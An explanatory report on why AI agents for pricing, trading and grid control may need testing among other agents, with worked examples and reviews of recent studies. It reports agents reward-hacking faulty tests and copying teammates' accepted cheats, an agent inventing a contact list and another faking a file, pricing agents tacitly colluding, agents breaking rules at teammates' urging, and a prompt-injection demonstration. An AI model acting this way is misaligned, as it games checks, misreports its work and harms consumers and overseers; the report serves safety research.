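# Pre-deployment interaction testing of AI agents in markets and critical infrastructure

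## What is interaction testing, and which AI agents is it for?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by planning steps, acting through software tools and adjusting to what happens. Interaction testing means trying out an agent, before release, among other agents or people who respond to what it does. Developers usually test an agent alone, by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. That may well be enough for an agent that tidies spreadsheets, but it is less clearly enough for one that sets prices, trades shares or helps to run a power grid, because after release it will work among others who react to it. Whether such agents need interaction testing depends on whether agents that pass alone fail among others often enough to matter, what evidence would show this, and how to build a test that catches the failure in time.

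### What an agent is

Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a loop in which an agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that only drafts a letter is not an agent by this definition, but it would be if it also sent the letter, read the reply and tried a different approach. Self-driving cars and chess engines also use this loop, which is older than language models.

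What an AI agent can affect depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts these into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance). An agent without action tools can still mislead its user, but it can't cause damage unless someone acts on its output.

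### Testing an agent alone

Suppose a supermarket chain wants an agent to set its shelf prices. The developer tests the agent on several hundred tasks drawn from last year's records, such as marking down yoghurt that expires tomorrow, passing on a rise in the wholesale price of butter, and finding the coffee price that would have earned the most. Each task has a correct answer or a formula for the profit, and the agent passes them all.

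This is an isolated test, a test of one agent in which no other agent or person reacts to what it does. The records include past prices from the supermarket across the road, but those prices can't change in response to the agent's. The rival's coffee price for that week stays at $5.00 whatever the agent charges.

Tests of trading agents also often leave out how the market would respond to the agent's trades. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 in which the agent produced actual trades and the researchers measured the results by backtest, simulation, benchmark or live trading. They class all 80 as "closed-loop", but a backtest replays past prices, which would not move even if the agent bought a million shares. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs, which are about the mildest market response to a trade.

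Developers have good reasons to test agents in isolation. The tests are cheap and repeatable, developers can give two agents the same test, and when something goes wrong they know which agent caused it. Another reason is institutional. In October 2025, three researchers at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI observed that most safety evaluations take place inside individual AI laboratories, while testing how agents behave together requires agents from several. They knew of no framework that required or even enabled laboratories to run such tests.

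### Testing it among others

In an interaction test, the agent acts alongside other agents or people who respond to it. Each of these others is a counterpart, and the mix of them, in the test or after release, is the counterpart population. One way to identify an interaction test is to ask whether the counterpart would have acted differently if the agent had. A simple program that always matches the lowest price in town can respond to the agent's prices, but a recording of even the shrewdest retailer cannot.

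The supermarket example shows how much this can matter. In an invented case, a jar of coffee costs the chain $3.00, both shops charge $5.00, and each sells 1,000 jars a week.

| The agent's price | Weekly profit if the rival stays at $5.00 | Weekly profit if the rival follows |
|---|---|---|
| $4.60 | $2,240 (1,400 jars) | $1,680 (1,050 jars) |
| $5.00 | $2,000 (1,000 jars) | $2,000 (1,000 jars) |
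| $5.40 | $1,680 (700 jars) | $2,280 (950 jars) |

When a pricing agent is tested against last year's records, cutting the price is the right answer and raising it is a mistake. The reverse is true when the same agent faces a rival whose own agent checks prices and follows them. The two agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can read the other's price on the shelf or the website.

The chain's owners might be pleased with $2,280, but shoppers now pay 40 cents more at both shops. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, observed it in a simulated market even among agents instructed not to collude. An interaction test of the pricing agent therefore has to measure what shoppers pay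 as well as what the chain earns. It also has to include plausible rivals, because the right-hand column of the table is irrelevant if the shop across the road is a discounter that never raises its prices.

### Copies, strangers and people

An agent can interact with copies of itself, with agents that belong to someone else, or with people, and these interactions require rather different tests.

Copies of the same agent are the easiest to test together, because the developer already has them. A test that uses only copies is called self-play. It is realistic for a chain that runs one pricing agent per shop, or for a coding tool that splits a job among several worker agents. Reid and colleagues note that each running copy has its own context and behaves as a separate entity, but a flaw in the shared design appears in all of them.

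Agents with different owners may have conflicting goals, and neither owner can inspect the other's agent. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by who is in charge: one organisation that governs every agent, several organisations under shared rules (as on an online marketplace), or nobody, as on the open internet. As control becomes less centralised, a developer can test its agent with a smaller share of the agents it will meet after deployment. Agents with different owners can also share the same design. Two rival supermarkets, for example, might buy the same agent from the same supplier, and Riemer and colleagues doubt that the two firms' decisions would still be independent.

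An agent's counterparts also include people, such as shoppers who switch to another store, a branch manager who overrides a price, or a grid operator who stops checking an agent's advice after accepting it several times. People learn and lose patience in ways that are hard to script. Some consumers now use their own agents to deal with a company's customer service, so a customer may be a person or an agent acting for one.

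### Which agents the question concerns

Most agents probably don't need interaction testing. Reid and colleagues found that companies tend to give their customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as pulling figures out of submitted documents, and often run only one agent at a time, with a clean hand-off to the next. Little can go wrong between agents that work this way. The case for interaction testing is strongest when others react to what the agent does and the harm would be hard to undo or would fall on people who never chose to use the agent.

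Agents that move prices, in shops or on exchanges, fit that description almost by definition, because a market consists of people and firms reacting to one another. These agents also raise a particular concern under competition law, which, as Riemer and colleagues point out, is based on the assumption that firms decide independently.

Interaction testing applies to agents that operate power, transport or computing systems because the parts of those systems depend on each other. A failure can spread from one part to the next (a cascade), possibly faster than a supervisor can step in.

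Other agents shape decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a loan refusal or a military response. SIPRI's researchers name government services, critical infrastructure and military operations as the areas where problems between agents could affect international security.

Stein gives a reason for testing all of these agents. Many run on the same few language models, so one bad update could cause the same mistake in many places at once, which is called a correlated failure. One scenario in the literature is an "agent bank run", in which thousands of financial agents withdraw deposits at the same moment. Stein also considers such large-scale risks "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised", and how much testing they justify depends partly on how soon that might change.

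### How far such agents are in use at the end of 2026

AI agents are now common, but agents that can act freely in markets or infrastructure are much rarer. Stein provides the broadest count, which covers 177,436 public tools that developers made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Over the same period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, and financial transactions were a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes. Downloads are an imperfect measure because someone can download a tool and never use it, and the count excludes tools that companies build privately.

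**Computing** is the furthest along. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-produced code changes every week, after human review. Some companies let help-desk agents reset passwords and grant access to systems. But Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups to describe the situation in mid-2026, had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several of its business functions.

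**Banks** report widespread use of agents. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, caution that the industry has no clear definition behind such claims. The work seems to be mostly internal. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions. The Singaporean bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. This is closer to a consequential decision, although the agents only write drafts.

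In a 2024 British survey, one AI use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. This doesn't really conflict with the 93% figure, which counts firms rather than uses and comes from two years later, after rapid change. "Autonomy" can also mean very little. British regulators are now updating their survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which lists payments by agents as an emerging use.

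**Shops** do not yet match the supermarket example. Retailers use AI to help set prices, and electronic shelf labels are spreading. But in an Associated Press story of 19 October, published by AsiaOne as *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), Asa Farquhar of the retail-technology company Relex Solutions said that stores often update those labels weekly and that price changes during the day are "exceedingly rare" in grocery. In July, Wells (2026), in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, reported that experts were advising grocers to prepare for agent-run operations, which suggests that few have them. Weekly updates would slow pricing agents' reactions to each other but not prevent them.

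**Power companies** mostly keep AI in an advisory role. Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that they use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. A tool from the American research body EPRI lets control-room staff ask questions about their alarm data in plain English. The US Department of Energy is funding more ambitious tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations* still finds little real-time autonomous control. For now, the most important interaction in a control room is probably between the software and the person reading its advice.

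**Trading** is the area where opinions about agents are hardest to reconcile with agent activity. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, wrote in September that agent features are becoming commonplace in the workflow tools of capital markets. Yet traders who spoke to the trade publication Risk.net in November thought that agents doing the trading were "a long way off". St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that their reasons were the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious stake in that forecast, and they may be overlooking agents that trade without a trading desk. Stein's collection already includes public tools that let an agent place trades or send cryptocurrency this way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, found that most of the evidence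 on agents' market conduct comes from simulations and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

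## Why might an agent that passes its tests alone fail among others?

How well an agent does depends on how it behaves and who it deals with. Let π be the agent's policy, the written or learned rule that turns its observations into actions. Let ν be the combined policies of all its counterparts. The agent's result is then J(π, ν), where J can be anything worth measuring, such as weekly profit or the price shoppers pay.

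An isolated test removes ν or holds it fixed at some ν₀, such as last year's price records. Passing the test shows that J(π, ν₀) is good enough. It doesn't show that J(π, ν) is good enough for any other ν, unless we have a separate reason to think J hardly depends on ν. In the supermarket example, the same price cut raised profit against a rival's recorded prices but lowered it against a rival that cut its price too.

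Counterparts' behavior after release, ν, can differ from the behavior assumed in testing, ν₀, for two reasons. First, the records used for testing may have been old or unrepresentative, which better data can fix. Second, counterparts respond to the agent, so ν depends on the agent's policy, π, and the relevant measure of performance is J(π, ν(π)). Better data can't fix this second problem because nobody can record responses to an agent that is not yet in use. These responses can take anywhere from milliseconds to months. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it is competing with dozens, and their strategies have adapted.

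This argument proves only that an agent can pass alone and fail among others. Such a failure would be emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction and that no participant shows it when tested alone. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent systemic risk in much the same way and calls its catalogue of such risks preliminary, with experiments to follow. How often such failures happen depends on how strongly the counterparts react and by what mechanism.

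### Two controllers that each work alone

The simplest case involves no learning or intent. A controller keeps the voltage on a street at a target by measuring the deviation x at each step and subtracting 1.2x. This overshoots slightly, but the deviation soon dies away. If a second, identical controller on the same street measures and acts at the same time, the two subtract 2.4x in total. The deviation then changes sign and grows by 40% at each step.

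| Step | Deviation with one controller | Deviation with two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.44 |

Both controllers measure x correctly and apply the same rule as in their tests, but together they subtract 2.4x. This turns x into −1.4x, so the deviation grows by 40% at every step. In general, n controllers that each subtract gx turn x into (1 − ng)x, and the deviation shrinks only if ng lies between 0 and 2. The system is therefore safe with only one controller when g = 1.2, and with at most three when g = 0.6. The safe value of g depends on n, which no test of a single controller can measure.

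This problem occurs in practice with rooftop solar panels. The inverters that connect them to the grid can raise or lower the local voltage, and their corrections start to oscillate, or "hunt", when the control curves are too steep, according to *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022). *Two-Layer Volt/VAR Control in Unbalanced Active Distribution Systems* (2019) gives a condition that rules this out: ‖I − γM‖ < 1. Here γ is the gain, M describes how strongly each inverter's output affects the voltage at every inverter, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which one round of corrections can multiply a deviation. In large networks, each inverter may have to react very weakly, according to *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015).

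A small change in settings can make a stable grid unstable. In simulations for *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025), making the curves 10% steeper caused a stable voltage to swing until it exceeded the grid's physical limits. The researchers had already tuned those curves close to the point of instability, so the result doesn't mean that a 10% change would destabilize the voltage on an ordinary street.

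### Feedback and strategic response

The controllers fail through feedback, because each one's output becomes the other's input. Pricing rules can fail in the same way. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million each for a book about flies. In Eisen's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, one seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then reset its own to 1.270589 times the first. Either rule gives a steady price if the rival's price is fixed, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 a day, doubling it roughly every three days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

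Those programs followed fixed formulas, whereas many counterparts pursue their own interests. They will look for the reply to π that benefits them most, so they tend to find its weak points. Suppose a purchasing agent accepts any offer at least 10% below list price. On last year's price lists, it saves 10% on every order. Once suppliers work out the rule, they can raise list prices by 12% and then offer 10% off, and the agent pays 0.8% more than the old list price.

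An agent can fail among others even when none of them is trying to exploit it. An agent that fishes a lake alone does well to leave some fish to breed, but if others fish there too, they may catch the fish it leaves. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents shared a renewable resource like this. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

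Some strategic failures require more than one agent. An agent tested alone, for example, has no other agent to form a coalition with. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that agents which avoid deceptive coalitions in isolated tests may form them inside certain communication networks. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call failures like this "structurally multi-agent" because they concern relations between participants.

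### Mistakes that coincide

If ten agents each make a certain mistake 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten make it together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If the agents are copies of one model reading the same data, that probability can be as high as 1%. Testing one agent alone can't distinguish these cases because its error rate is 1% in both.

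Copies of one agent make as many mistakes on average as independent agents, but they make them at the same time. If each of ten independent agents errs 1% of the time, at least one errs on 9.6% of occasions. Ten perfectly correlated copies err on only 1% of occasions, but all ten err together. This matters when the surrounding system can absorb one mistake but not ten, as when many agents withdraw deposits from a bank at once. Correlated failure is also hard for any one firm to avoid. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off through correlated failures.

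Buying agents from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random would match one time in three. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations may overstate the models' similarity because the paper measured both models' errors against the same outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

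*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader objection: models may agree because some questions are easy for all of them and others are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, and two unrelated models get exactly that half right. They will be right and wrong together every time, while a naive calculation from their 50% scores predicts this only half the time. The mistakes coincide whatever the cause, so the objection matters most for choosing a remedy. A different model helps if the cause is a shared flaw, but probably won't if the cause is a hard question.

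### Shared records

An agent may behave differently among others because it reads what they write. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws is known as reward hacking. With the same model weights, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared file.

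Vaid argues that the label acts as permission and the teammate's code supplies a method. Part of the effect occurred without a teammate. When one added sentence told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A developer could reproduce this failure in an isolated test by planting the file, but only if they thought to do so.

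Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Mixing models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading.

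### Cascades and clashes of timing

In a cascade, one part's failure creates conditions that the next part can't handle. Suppose three servers each carry 40 units of traffic and can carry at most 50. Each has passed a load test at 50. If one fails, the other two must carry 60 each, so they fail too.

Failures often spread among language-model agents through plausible errors. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that omits the departure airport. The booking agent usually deals with executives from head office, so it books as it would for them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in a chain. A flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors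 they received.

Agents can also block each other by acting at the same time. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If every diner picks up the fork on the left and holds on to it, nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. When five copies of the same model acted at once, deadlock occurred in 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random moves led to deadlock in only 13% of runs, because diners moving at random are less likely to all reach for the same side.

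When the diners took turns, three of the five models never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than before, mostly because its copies kept waiting. Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, and these models are about a year old. The finding more likely to last is that much depended on how the interaction was arranged. Gemini's deadlock rate was still 87% with one round of messages before each move, but fell to zero with three. It also fell to zero when alternate diners were told to reach for opposite sides first.

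### When an isolated test is enough

Many failures in groups of agents have little to do with their interaction. Yang and colleagues call a failure "inherited" if it stays much the same after researchers remove the link between the agents, and isolated tests can catch such failures. Isolated tests can also lead researchers to overestimate how often a group will err. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which treats single-agent testing as an essential baseline, notes that agents can correct one another by voting. If three agents each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, though voting doesn't help if their errors are perfectly correlated.

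Isolated testing is also adequate for an agent too small to affect the system around it. If ν doesn't react to π, π can be tested against a good recording of ν. One home battery that charges whenever power is cheap has no visible effect on the price. But the relevant size is the combined size of all the agents following the same rule. If 100,000 batteries each draw 5 kilowatts, they add 500 megawatts of demand in the same cheap hour, about the output of a mid-sized power station. In the controller example, a gain of 0.001 looks negligible, but 2,000 such controllers reach the limit. Even a small agent can still be harmed by counterparts that weren't in its recording.

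Enforced limits are a stronger reason to expect results from testing an agent alone to hold among other agents. If the payment system itself refuses any refund above $100, no customer or rival agent can talk the refund agent into paying $500. The developer can test the limit on its own because it doesn't depend on what the agent or its counterparts do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) develops this idea formally. Its guarantees hold for any agent that can act only through tools the designers have checked, though some checks depend on which tools the designers combine. A limit also covers only what it specifies, so a cap on each refund does not limit the number of refunds.

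### Checking each part under stated assumptions

Engineers can use a general method called assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about a whole system from tests of its parts. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ to mean that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds only within the authorised limit if the policy service supplies valid authorisations. Someone else then checks the policy service. If its guarantee matches the agent's assumption, the two checks cover the pair without anyone having to run the agent and the service together.

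Applied to the two controllers, the method could require each to guarantee a gain of at most 0.9, assuming the other's is also at most 0.9. The total is then at most 1.8, which is below 2, and at those settings the deviation goes 10, −8, 6.4 and dies away. An inspector could check each controller separately against this limit and would reject both of the originals. However, local checks tend to be over-cautious. *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) notes that such measures can penalise an inverter for having many connections even when most are weak.

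Guarantees about language models can only be probabilistic. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose contracts that hold with a measured probability and show how to combine them. If three parts each keep their guarantee 99% of the time, all three do so at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. With a hundred parts, the same bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so it gives no assurance. Bensalem and colleagues designed their scheme for successive safety checks on one agent, and they call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in the field.

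### Where the assumptions fail for language-model agents

The method requires an interface precise enough that assumptions about it can be stated, but language-model agents often exchange ordinary prose. Fixed forms help because a booking agent can detect, for example, that the departure airport field is empty. But Reid and colleagues point out that two companies can fill in the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", and mean different things by it.

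A guarantee must also hold for every input the assumption allows. An engineer can list those inputs for a thermostat, but the inputs to an agent that reads files and messages include whatever its counterparts write. Vaid's experiments show how far a few lines in a shared file can shift behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, found no general framework for verifying multi-agent systems part by part and lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

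Someone then has to confirm that the counterparts satisfy the assumption. A company can do this for its own agents but usually can't inspect a supplier's. The counterparts may also change while the system runs, in ways that a contract written beforehand would not cover. Reid and colleagues, for example, describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions led an agent to open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot.

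Finally, every part can keep its contract while the whole system does something that no contract forbids. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone, if the outcome requires one capability from each. For example, if one agent can read customer files and the other can send email outside the company, together they can leak the files. Spera also found that 42.6% of the tool-use records in two public benchmarks contained steps that needed several capabilities at once, so this structure is common, though the outcomes were not necessarily harmful.

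A broader contract could forbid that leak once somebody had thought of it, but tacit collusion is harder to specify in a contract. The two supermarkets could limit their agents to coffee prices between $4.50 and $5.50 and forbid them to exchange messages. Both agents could follow these rules and still charge shoppers 40 cents more.

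## What evidence would show that testing agents alone is not enough?

An agent can pass a test alone and fail among other agents. To show that testing agents alone is not enough, evidence would also need to show that this happens often with the agents people build, and that a better isolated test would miss the problem. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to both points. Some of their most striking numbers have little to do with the other agents, so it helps to decide what would count as proof before looking at the results.

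### When a score cannot tell two agents apart

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) says that a test score does not identify a property, such as honesty, if two agents can get the same score but differ in that property. In one example, a customer-service agent asks questions and works out a solution, while another immediately offers a full refund. Both leave the customer satisfied and get the same score, but the second may attract people with invented complaints.

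Two agents can get the same score in an isolated test (M) but behave differently among other agents (φ). For example, two pricing agents might both find the most profitable coffee price in last year's records. Against a rival that reacts, one might keep undercutting at $4.60 while the other raises its price to $5.40 and waits for the rival to follow. Shoppers would pay the second agent 80 cents more.

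The definition is very easy to satisfy, because one pair of agents is enough and nobody need ever have built them. Cherep, Singh and Maes are also arguing for a research programme, not reporting an experiment, and they accept that ordinary benchmarks work well when the score does identify the property. To show that real agents need interaction tests, a study should meet four more demanding conditions:

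1. It runs the same model under the same rules, alone and in company. Otherwise the difference could come from the model.
2. It keeps the wording of the prompt constant. Instructions for a team usually contain sentences that instructions for one agent don't, and a single sentence can change what a language model does.
3. It finds a difference large enough to change a decision about release. With enough runs, a rise in errors from 1.0% to 1.1% can be statistically significant and still matter to nobody.
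4. It shows that isolated scores fail to predict behaviour in company. If every agent cheated exactly five times as often in a team, developers could keep testing agents alone and multiply by five.

### The same agent, alone and in company

Vaid's 17 experiments on reward hacking come closest to meeting these conditions. Vaid preregistered all of them, fixing the design and predictions before running them. This is reassuring because Vaid has a stake in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. They covered six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

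Each programming problem contained one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and explain the fault. Cheating agents typically wrote code that checked for that test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

Luna agents worked in teams of four or sixteen for three rounds, with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 4% among those that saw only honest work, and 7% among agents working alone.

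Team members that saw a cheat may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. An agent in a live team saw only honest work if none of its teammates had cheated, which may have happened mostly on problems where cheating was hard. In later experiments, Vaid wrote the file beforehand and gave different versions to otherwise identical agents. An accepted cheat still had a large effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents never did. This time the file didn't mark any work as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

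An earlier study was stricter about giving agents the same prompt in both settings. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, asked six models how far they agreed with 90 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and repeated each question 12 times. The models answered alone, in groups of six copies, and in a mixed group with one agent from each model. Even models answering alone were told that they were part of a group. Each group discussed the statement for four rounds. The researchers found no significant difference between solitary answers and those of the first agent to speak in a group, which had nothing to read yet, so any later shift must have come from the discussion.

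*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents only in teams. Teams of two to six agents carried out 900 software and data engineering tasks, each containing a planted hazard. In some tasks, one agent has a firm rule to follow and its teammates invite it to break the rule. Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule in 10.1% of the turns that the researchers judged, and Qwen-3.5-35B in 0.9%. In others, one agent starts with a false claim, and between 18% and 40% of the later responses treated it as true, depending on the model. These numbers are useful for comparing models and team designs, but they can't show how much working in a team contributed to the failures, because the study didn't measure how often the same agents would fail alone.

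### What one sentence in the prompt can do

In Vaid's live teams, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty and they had seen nobody else's work. That was almost five times the rate among agents working alone. The sentence about accepting code that passed the visible tests caused this, and it also led many agents working alone to cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents (6%) in a team with an empty file cheated.

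Being in a team therefore made no visible difference until there was something to read, so the 87-point rise from 7% to 94% combines the effects of the sentence and the teammate's cheat. With the sentence present throughout, one accepted cheat raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna from 44% to 96%, a smaller but still very large increase of 52 percentage points.

Erisken and colleagues found that models' answers to moral statements depended on the wording. They rewrote each statement to express the opposite view and reversed the answer scale, so that a consistent model would give the same number as before, but most models did not. Their answers to statements about harming some people to help others changed a lot, sometimes crossing the neutral point. The effect of discussion also depended on the wording. In mixed groups, discussion clearly shifted the answers to the original statements about harm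 (an effect size of 0.42, where 0 means no difference and 1 a complete one), but the effect was 0.00 with the reversed statements. A developer could not tell from these results whether a group is more willing to accept harm than its members are.

### Would the difference change a decision?

A developer would probably reject GPT-5.6 Luna for cheating 44% of the time, before learning that the rate can reach 96%. The older GPT-4.1 is a better example of what testing agents alone can miss. The share of its agents that cheated rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in the file to 86% with one. A developer might release an agent with a 9% cheating rate and monitor it more closely, but would be unlikely to release one with a rate of 86%.

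The effect doesn't appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat, so testing it alone would have given the right answer. This may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The effect doesn't appear on every task either. When Vaid gave the large networks a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The evidence that a cheat spreads through networks therefore comes from one problem, and anyone who had tested only the other would have concluded that it doesn't spread.

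The harm also depends on how long the habit lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A developer could apparently limit the damage by starting new conversations often.

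The shifts that Erisken and colleagues measured are too small to settle the question. They compared single models with groups of copies in 12 cases (six models, each with two wordings). Six cases showed a clear difference and a seventh was borderline, but the effect size was 0.32 in one case and 0.12 or less in all the others. Even the significant results are weaker than they look, because the test treats the six answers from one group as separate observations, although the researchers had chosen a prompt that usually brought the group to a single answer. The answers were also only ratings, and no agent acted on them.

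Mazumder and colleagues built a benchmark in which they gave the first agent in a team a marked piece of information, such as a security rule, and recorded how far it travelled. With GPT-4.1 mini, it got 76% of the way through a simple chain on average, but only 49% of the way when several agents passed their work to one agent to merge. For all four models, the information travelled the least far with merging. Some of these losses would matter to a user. In one case, the merging agent wrote a complete deployment plan but left out a rule that all software had to come from an approved source. A test that checked only whether the plan was valid would have passed it. The researchers did not measure how often such omissions made the team's work fail, so it is hard to judge how much harm they do.

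### Do isolated scores predict behaviour in a group?

Vaid's comparison of models is the best evidence that testing agents alone can miss differences in how they behave together. With no accepted cheat in the file, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With 78 agents in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. With one accepted cheat in the file, the rates were 86% and 58%. A developer who chose GPT-4.1 because it looked slightly more honest at first would have picked the model that copied far more. This nearly matches the definition's case of similar scores and different behaviour, but the starting scores come from agents in a team setting with no cheat in view, not from agents working entirely alone.

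Another of Vaid's experiments shows that two good components can make a poor system. An AI reviewer read each submission and was nearly perfect when tested alone, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then read the code with the reviewer's label, 59 cheated, even though the label was almost always "rejected". Measuring the reviewer's accuracy did not reveal this problem because a rejected cheat stays in the file, where other agents can copy it.

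In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether agents will make an effort that mainly helps someone else. Economists call this problem moral hazard when the effort is costly and others can't observe it. In the game, two agents each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay 0.10 to check its partner's list and post a warning. If both agents check, warn and choose correctly, each earns 0.55 (0.15 for its own choice plus 0.50 for the team's success, minus 0.10 for checking). If both answer their own questions instead, each earns 0.35.

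Malenfant asked five models to work out which choice had the higher payoff. Four were always right, and the fifth was right 99.7% of the time. In the game, however, their teams succeeded at very different rates.

| Model | Understood the payoffs | Replies in a valid format | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
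| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 99.7% | 68.9% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 48.9% | 0% |

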